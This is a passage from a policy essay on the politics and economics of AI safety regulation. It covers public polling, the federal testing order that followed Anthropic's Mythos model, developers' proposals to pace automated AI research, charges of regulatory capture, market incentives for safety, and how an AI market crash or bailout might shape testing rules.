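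The AP-NORC poll surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most also gave high importance to economic growth. These answers don't show how much growth people would give up for safety.

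Polls about specific rules also find large majorities, but many of their sponsors campaign for regulation. One such sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The group told them that President Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced models for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan. Trump's name probably raised that figure. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that in the same group's polling, 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing before release. Most Republican voters therefore wanted a stricter rule than the voluntary one Trump approved in June.

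The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, tested how much wording mattered by asking 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The highest figures come from questions that offer no alternative. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, found that 89% supported independent review of models before release and 80% supported a federal power to block dangerous ones. Each of these surveys found a majority for required testing, so that majority is probably real, even if 89% overstates its size.

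Even if many people support safety rules, few may vote on the issue. A Financial Times column from spring 2026, *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, argued that voters were not pushing politicians to act on AI because most people encountered it only as consumers. The column underestimated how angry voters would become about data centers, but it may still be right about safety. People who ask for "regulation" may also mean protection for their jobs, which Fortune (2026) describes as the AI issue that matters most to Americans.

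A small number of committed voters could decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters would change their vote over model testing, and 80% of them want it. A candidate who supports testing gains 2.4% of the electorate and loses 0.6%, for a net gain of 1.8 points. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI, since AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

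### Mythos and the federal testing plan

Spending on chips lets developers train larger models, which have usually been more capable. Better training methods also contribute, so the boom explains only part of the progress. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length grows almost elevenfold in two years. Faster progress brings a model with a frightening ability sooner, perhaps before governments have prepared for it.

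Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was such a model. The public hardly noticed at first. The Financial Times column quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim as saying that the launch was not near the top of any major news site's homepage. Officials took the model more seriously, and by early May the White House was openly considering tests before release. The previous December, the same administration had been trying to stop states from regulating AI.

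The argument inside the government soon turned to who would do the testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluated models that companies shared voluntarily, and Kahn reports that the department wanted to keep the lead. Intelligence agencies wanted the job too. When Kevin Hassett suggested a system like drug licensing, Susie Wiles replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Block's theory helps explain the contest between agencies. A new danger gives officials a reason to ask for more power, even when they also worry about business confidence.

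AI investment grew quickly throughout these months, so the financial explanation alone would predict more resistance to testing. Trump did cancel the first order in May, but he signed a milder version twelve days later. Without Mythos or a similar model, there would probably have been no order at all. This is a single case, but the sequence of events is clear, and it is better evidence than the ballot results that a boom can produce safety rules.

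However, US officials had reacted to one alarming model, Mythos, without settling on a rule for all models with the same abilities. Kahn reports that the government watched the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely, even though tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute found it almost as capable as Mythos.

### Developers who ask for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Signers who are paid partly in shares could lose money if development slowed. Signing a letter carries little risk, however, when the government seems unlikely to act on it.

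Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described the laws he wanted. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposals are still among the stricter kinds of safety rules.

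The effect of the wait would depend on how much of the research AI does. If a new generation of models takes a year to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most a quarter, and by less if people and older models keep working in the meantime. If AI systems could build the next generation in 30 days, a full 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days and reduce the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. Evaluators would have time to examine each model before it influenced its successor.

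A boom gives developers a reason to want a law that makes them all wait, even if each could slow down voluntarily. When investors reward whichever company is ahead, a developer that waits alone may lose customers and funding to its rivals. Such a law removes much of this disadvantage, at least within one country. But insiders have reasons besides wealth to ask for restraint. More than a thousand executives and experts called for a pause in 2023, before most of the boom, according to the Financial Times column.

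### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated companies instead of the public (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge is plausible because many compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. Testing that costs $100 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a developer that brings in $50 billion, but 20% at one that brings in $500 million. A leading company may also seek a restriction because it hurts competitors, as the South Sea Company's part in the Bubble Act illustrates.

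Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California and New York did with their revenue thresholds. But an exemption would not help a company just above the threshold, and a start-up that hoped to build a frontier model would eventually reach it.

The wait is harder to explain as an attempt to hurt smaller competitors, because it would first restrict the companies with the strongest models. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, the delay formula implies that postponing all its profits by 60 to 90 days would cost shareholders about $33 billion to $49 billion. The real loss would be smaller because the wait would apply to research, not sales of existing models. Still, a company that cared only about its profits could have proposed something cheaper, such as required testing without a wait.

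The proposal's opponents have financial interests too, so legislators can't tell from motives whether the rule is good. A rule can also protect the public while helping the companies that asked for it, as aircraft licensing did after 1926. Legislators should care most about what the rule would do, but evidence about motives can help them decide how far to trust a developer's advice on the details.

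The best evidence that a developer sincerely wants safety rules would be its support for rules that hurt it more than its rivals. Examples include legal responsibility for harm to outsiders, or a capability limit that only its own next model would exceed. Keeping the same position when its place in the race changes would also be some evidence, because a leader might want rules that keep others from catching up, while a company that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

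Private lobbying is more informative than public statements. Anthropic has funded a group that supports safety rules, and it limited access to Mythos before any law required it to. Both actions are some evidence of sincerity, although they may also have improved its reputation. OpenAI's position is less clear. Sam Altman supported the September call for a slowdown, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, is a main donor to Leading the Future, which favors light regulation. Brockman may have given the money for his own reasons, so the amendments OpenAI's lobbyists ask for when Congress writes a bill would be a fairer test of the company's position.

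Now that Anthropic is a public company, share prices can also be used to test whether investors think the plan would mainly protect it from competition. If they do, Anthropic's shares should rise relative to those of other developers when the plan becomes more likely to pass. If its shares fell relative to the others, it would be harder to argue that the plan served Anthropic's shareholders. Neither result would show what Amodei believes.

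### When customers pay for safety

Developers also spend money on safety when no law requires it, because customers will pay more for a model that causes them fewer problems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out when this happens. In its setup, one developer sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer clients. If the model gives bad advice, the agency loses money or reputation, while the developer loses nothing directly.

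The model has four steps. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each customer over the fee. Each customer can then add its own safety training, and finally the customers compete for sales. The developer has a reason to spend on safety training because a safer AI system saves its customers money, and the developer can take part of that saving through a higher fee.

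With a flat subscription fee, Tsoy's results imply that the developer improves on the model's original level of safety only if

m × φ × ρ × min(s, d) > p

- m is the number of customers.
- φ is the share of the gains that the developer wins in bargaining.
- ρ measures how well the developer's training carries over to customers' tasks, from 0 to 1.
- s is what a customer would save from the first unit of safety training.
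- d is what that unit would cost the customer to do itself.
- p is what a unit costs the developer.

The formula uses the smaller of s and d because a customer will not pay more for safety than the safety saves it, or more than it would cost the customer to do the same work itself. Suppose that φ and ρ are both one half, s is 4, and d and p are both 1. With ten customers, the left side is 2.5, so the developer spends money on safety. With three customers, it is 0.75, so the developer does not. The first unit would cost 1 and bring the developer and its customers a combined gain of 1.5, but the customers would keep half of that gain.

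A boom should increase customers' spending on safety by bringing in more customers and enlarging the market. Competition among customers pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, but it also lowers their profits, which can leave them with less reason to invest.

Tsoy finds that fines and minimum standards can raise total spending on safety, though very strict ones may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. If total liability stays the same, moving existing legal responsibility from customers to the developer changes only the developer's fee, because the developer passes the cost back to customers. New penalties usually increase safety spending when training can prevent most accidents, but they also make AI less profitable.

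The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks. It also omits people harmed by an AI system that neither they nor their suppliers chose to use. Its logic suggests that if criminals used an AI system to attack a hospital that had never bought it, the hospital's losses would not appear in s. No customer would pay a higher fee to prevent the attack, so the developer would have no commercial reason to spend more, apart from its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit.

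A law can make developers account for outsiders' losses by making someone in the supply chain pay for them. In one version of Tsoy's model, customers do some of their own safety training, and doubling the total amount of training halves the number of accidents. The total they choose then rises with the square root of accident costs. If outsiders lose eight times as much as customers do, charging customers for those losses makes accidents nine times as expensive for them and triples the amount of training.

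Making a company pay for harm after it happens deters the harm only if the company can afford to pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth, and the threat of a larger fine would then have little further effect. To prevent harm on that scale, a government would have to require precautions before a model is trained or released. Customers who want a reliable product have little reason to demand those precautions.

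## What would a market crash do to AI safety regulation?

A crash would shrink the AI wealth that a safety rule puts at risk, which suggests that governments would regulate more strictly afterwards. But a crash would also affect officials' fears, voters' anger and the pace of AI development. It could change any term in the inequality given earlier, in which a government weighs the votes it gains from safety (S) against the votes it loses (b) for each dollar of damage to AI wealth (W) and investment (I).

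| Possible effect of a crash | Change in the inequality | Conditions that would make it strong |
|---|---|---|
| There is less wealth to protect | W and I fall | The fall lasts and companies stop building |
| Voters turn against the industry | b falls | Ordinary savers lose money and know whom to blame |
| The government protects the industry | b rises | Officials fear that more bad news would spread the losses to lenders and jobs |
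| AI seems less dangerous | S falls | Spending cuts delay new models |

A crash would leave less wealth to protect, but resistance to a rule may weaken more slowly than share prices fall. In the earlier made-up example, the government accepted a strict rule when AI-linked shares were worth 100 but not when they were worth 300. It would accept the rule again only if their value fell below 200, a drop of more than a third.

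Debt slows the change further. When the indebted company in the earlier example lost a fifth of its revenue, its shares lost two-thirds of their value, but a one-year delay would still cost its shareholders four-fifths as much money as before.

In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI crash if they refused to rescue the companies. The industry would also find it harder to fight regulation. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault*, opponents of regulation look suspect after a scandal and may have less money. However, Wang and Chen note that, unlike housing bubbles, the AI boom has not involved broad household borrowing. Fewer families would lose their homes, so voters might be less angry than they were after 2008.

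After a crash, frightened officials might avoid any announcement that could scare investors further. Trout and colleagues describe how fear multiplied the cost of the September 11 attacks. Direct loss of life and property accounted for about $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion in losses. Insurers withdrew terrorism coverage, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines because their loans required it. An official who expected a similar chain of events in AI might postpone even a mild testing rule.

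A crash could easily make the danger from AI seem to shrink more than it did. If developers had less money for training, frightening models like Claude Mythos might appear less often. A crash could therefore have some of the effects of a pause, and safety rules might be less necessary for a while. But existing models would still work, and creditors would sell a bankrupt company's chips instead of destroying them. Cheap chips could help smaller developers catch up, and developers short of money might spend less on testing.

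These effects would probably come at different speeds. A government can try to reassure investors within days, while investigations and new laws usually take months or years.

### Why a crash law would be about debt

After a crash, legislators want to know how people lost their money. The laws that followed Enron and the 2008 crisis therefore dealt with auditors, hidden debts and bank capital. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) uses financial crises as a case study of how Congress handles future dangers, including those from AI. But a fall in AI-linked shares would not show that AI safety rules had been too weak in the way that a banking crisis exposes weak banking rules.

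A proposal in Congress already fits this pattern. On October 28, 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies or the financial institutions that invested in them. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reports that it calls for insolvent companies to go through bankruptcy, for executives who broke the law to face consequences, and for companies to disclose more about AI debt. It also calls for aid to households and protection for retirement savings. None of the measures Luckey describes concerns testing AI models.

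The cause of the crash could change this. Trout and colleagues list three possible triggers: a catastrophic AI failure, a regulatory shock and disappointing profits. If an AI disaster drove investors away, a law addressing the cause of their losses would be a safety law. If investors blamed a new rule, legislators would be more likely to repeal it than to add others. Disappointing profits would lead to questions about debt and accounting. They seem the most likely trigger, given how much investors already worry about whether AI spending will pay off.

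Some critics would blame a crash on weak AI rules whatever triggered it. *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) argues that rules on AI products would restrain unrealistic valuations. It cites Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who observed that deregulation came before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis and the 2008 crisis. The comparison is weak because the United States had few AI rules to remove, and Sinha's doubts about what AI can do are out of date. Still, politicians might use the argument after a crash to justify including AI products in a financial law.

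### Coffee's case for acting quickly

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks financial reformers can win only while the public is angry. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "latent group", whose members share an interest but are too scattered to organize. Investors are such a group, and a small, wealthy industry usually defeats them. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organize them, and Congress passes a law. Once the public loses interest, regulators write weak rules and lobbyists get parts of the law repealed. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

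*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) suggests that the laws of the 1930s survived because the crash of 1929 produced vivid villains whose conduct the reforms targeted. After 2008, the public hated bailouts but cared little about how much banks could borrow. Many voters also liked easy credit, so the industry could promise that looser rules would bring more of it. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them.

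The people whom AI might endanger are an even larger and more scattered group than investors, so Coffee's theory should apply to them. A safety law might also last longer than a banking law, because testing AI models does not make mortgages more expensive. But the people blamed for an AI crash would probably be executives who borrowed too much, and their conduct would be a much better argument for reforming debt rules than for requiring tests.

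Coffee also thinks American reform depends on the liberal party being dominant when the crisis comes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to join them. A crash in early 2027 could therefore cause a lot of anger but produce no law, and the anger might fade before a new president took office.

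*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) points out that scholars who welcome crisis laws and scholars who distrust them often both assume that crises drive financial legislation. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, tested this assumption by examining 25 important American banking laws (Romano, 2024). She counted a law as a crisis law if Congress passed it during the Depression, the savings and loan crisis or the crisis of 2007–10, or within two years after one of them. Ten of the 25 laws qualified.

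Those periods cover about 23 of the 108 years from 1914 to 2021, so Congress passed major banking laws about two and a half times as often during them as at other times. A crisis makes reform more likely, but Coffee goes too far in saying that democratic majorities can defeat the industry "only at such moments". Romano's crises don't include the dot-com crash, so we can learn little from these figures about what follows a fall in technology shares alone.

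*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) finds that surprises as varied as close elections, a huge bank merger and a pandemic have led to major legislative efforts, and concludes that nobody can reliably predict which events will do so. For AI, an alarming model may matter more than a crash. Mythos, for example, led to the testing order of June 2026 while the boom was still growing.

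### Romano's case against crisis laws

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano argues that laws written in a crisis are usually bad. Legislators do not yet know what caused the crisis, but voters and the press demand action, so they adopt existing proposals, many of which advocates had designed for other problems. For example, Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on company accounts, required independent audit committees, although research gave little reason to think they would prevent accounting failures. Congress also tends to leave difficult decisions to agencies and set them impossible deadlines. By the first anniversary of Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, agencies had missed 104 of its deadlines.

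Coffee accepts that hurried laws contain mistakes but thinks Congress and regulators soon correct them, while Romano thinks the mistakes last. Both professors cite the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that auditors check companies' internal controls. Coffee says regulators and Congress quickly cut it back, starting by relaxing it for smaller companies in 2006. Romano says it took eight years to exempt just the smallest companies. They agree that the rule was too expensive for small companies and disagree mainly about whether it was corrected quickly.

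If a crash led to a testing law, it would most plausibly be through the kind of ready-made proposal Romano criticizes. Supporters of testing could copy existing bills and state laws and try to add them to a law about AI debt. The testing rule would not fix the cause of the crash, but its merits would not depend on the crash either. Its drafters could also have worked on it for years, while the people writing the debt rules would have had only weeks.

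Hurried amendments could still make a good draft worse. Romano warns that financial rules go out of date quickly because the industry keeps changing, and this is at least as true of AI. For instance, a law that covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would miss dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less.

Romano's solution is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Romano and Levin (2021) make the same case in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*. Romano also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and try out rules on a small scale. Small trials would suit AI well, since nobody yet knows which tests best reveal dangerous abilities.

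Automatic expiry would be riskier. After several calm years, voters might think the danger had passed, and by Coffee's reasoning a well-organized industry could then easily block renewal. Congress could instead require a review every few years but keep the law in force unless it voted for a change.

### The dispute over a "backstop"

A government might rescue AI companies instead of regulating them. In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" for financing the company's data centers (Gizmodo, *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*). She said loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" (AFP, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025).

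Lenders charge less interest if they believe the government would help the borrower repay, even if the government has promised nothing. Suppose a lender sees a 10% chance each year that a borrower will default and repay nothing. To break even, the lender must charge 11.1% interest. If the lender thinks the government would cover half of such defaults, the chance of a loss falls to 5% and the break-even rate to 5.3%. On $100 billion of debt, that saves the borrower almost $6 billion a year.

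Friar, Sam Altman and David Sacks quickly denied that a rescue was planned. Friar wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* quotes Sacks as promising "no federal bailout for AI", and Altman as saying that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

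OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other help. In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the company had requested a wider tax credit to cover data centers, as well as grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support essential industries. A tax credit is consistent with Altman's denial, but loan guarantees are harder to reconcile with it. Warren suspected OpenAI of tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to save it. The company's borrowing does not prove this, since a company that only wanted to build as fast as possible would also borrow heavily.

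In 2026 the discussion moved from guarantees to ownership. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies, though no legal mechanism existed. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described Altman's idea that each leading developer should give the government a 5% stake. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that this could create a conflict of interest for regulators. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, and by the delay formula, a 90-day wait would cost the government about $1 billion, roughly five times its loss on Intel.

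### Can a government promise not to help?

Trout and colleagues argue that the government is society's insurer of last resort, whatever it says beforehand. Once a collapse threatens the economy, a rescue may cost less than letting it happen, so a government that promised not to intervene would have good reason to break its word. Sacks ruled out a bailout, then warned less than three weeks later of a recession if AI investment reversed. Investors know the government has this incentive to intervene. If lenders expect help, they charge less for risky loans, and companies borrow more.

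The argument is stronger for lenders than for AI developers. When a large bank fails, its losses can bring down other banks, and Coffee thinks a rescue may sometimes be the soundest way to prevent this. A failed developer's models and data centers still exist, and a bankruptcy court can sell them or let the company keep operating. The government might therefore let a developer go bankrupt but rescue the insurers and funds that had lent to it. Any conditions on the rescue would apply to those lenders and probably limit their risky loans, not require anyone to test AI models. A developer would be more likely to get direct help if officials thought its failure would give China the lead in AI.

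Opponents of a rescue want Congress to prepare now for bailout demands. Sherer makes that case in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. A clear law against rescues would be more credible than an official's promise, but a frightened Congress could repeal it.

### Could a rescue carry safety conditions?

The American bank rescue of 2008 limited dividends and executive pay. A rescue of an AI developer could similarly require outside testing before each release. The testing would protect the government's money as well as the public, because a disaster could bankrupt the rescued company. Rescued companies sometimes accept rules unrelated to their finances. General Motors, for example, supported stricter fuel-economy standards while the Treasury owned most of it.

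Railroads are a less encouraging precedent. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that from 1862 the US government gave railroad companies land and cheap loans. In return it obtained low rates for its freight and passengers, but small towns with only one line had no protection from high rates. Congress did not ban unfair treatment of customers until 1887. A government that rescued an AI developer today might bargain for cheap access to models for its agencies and neglect safety.

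Even people who want conditions on public support for AI companies may not want safety conditions. The Brookings article proposes that supported companies give others open and fair access to their computing power and models. That would help competition, but unrestricted access to a model like Mythos could also help criminals. An agreement would have to specify which models the access rule covered.

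*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. A company that receives a loan has to sign a contract, which can include a testing requirement, but covert help usually comes without any agreement. Voters' dislike of bailouts could therefore push politicians toward covert help, which is harder to attach conditions to.

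Trout and colleagues propose that the government agree on terms with AI developers before a disaster. Their model is the American system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is the last backstop. In return for similar government backing, AI developers could accept security requirements, disclose more and pay premiums. The federal terrorism insurance program set up after September 11 required less in return, and there is evidence that it encouraged risk-taking.

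This proposal covers damage from AI accidents, not investment losses, so it would not itself rescue developers from a market crash. But timing would matter for any kind of aid. Developers have little reason to accept conditions while private investors will fund them, and officials have little time to write good conditions during a panic. The best time to negotiate conditions may be after lenders have become cautious but before a large company fails.

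### The decline of autumn 2026

AI-linked shares fell far enough in the autumn of 2026 to provide a partial test of how a crash would affect safety regulation. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reports. On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite was at 24,187, according to Xinhua, about an eighth below its October record. That was within 1% of its close after the November 5 plunge, so the broad market had stopped falling quickly but had not recovered.

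Congress passed no safety law for frontier models during those two months. Trump spoke more favorably of guardrails in November but still opposed robust regulation. The Casar–Waters resolution is nonbinding, and Casar hoped for a vote on it early in the new Congress.

The government took more concrete steps to help the industry. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that on November 12 the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The following week the Senate approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make it easier to build data centers and the energy projects they need. By November 25 the bill was before the House.

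Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see these measures as parts of a covert bailout, a claim that goes beyond the evidence. They also include in the bailout the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data-center debt from certain rules, but the commission announced that decision in August, before share prices fell in the autumn. The permitting bill had support from both parties, and its backers would have had reason to hurry even if share prices hadn't fallen, because the new Congress would meet in January. The bill also concerns construction, not the safety of models.

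The liability proposal matters more for safety, because developers who pay less when their models help hackers have less reason to prevent it. The White House presented the change as an update to aging rules. Limits on liability can help if they make companies more willing to report incidents. Whether this proposal would improve safety depends on how much protection it gives and whether companies must report an incident to receive it.

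So the early response looks more like protection than restraint, but the fall was too small to be a good test of what a crash would do. If AI-linked shares had tripled from 100 to 300 and then lost a quarter, they would still be worth 225, more than twice their value before the boom. The strict rule in the earlier example would still lose the government 4.5 votes and gain it only 4. Investment had not collapsed either. In late October the four biggest spenders still planned to spend more in 2026 than they had forecast in January.

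Two months is also little time for legislation. Sarbanes-Oxley came more than two years after technology shares peaked, and Dodd-Frank came almost three years after the market peak of 2007. The midterm elections, the September warnings from AI developers and the dispute over data centers all affected policy in the same weeks, so even a new safety law would have been hard to attribute to falling prices. The Democratic majorities elected in November had not yet taken their seats, so their votes could not yet show whether the loss of AI wealth had made them more willing to regulate.
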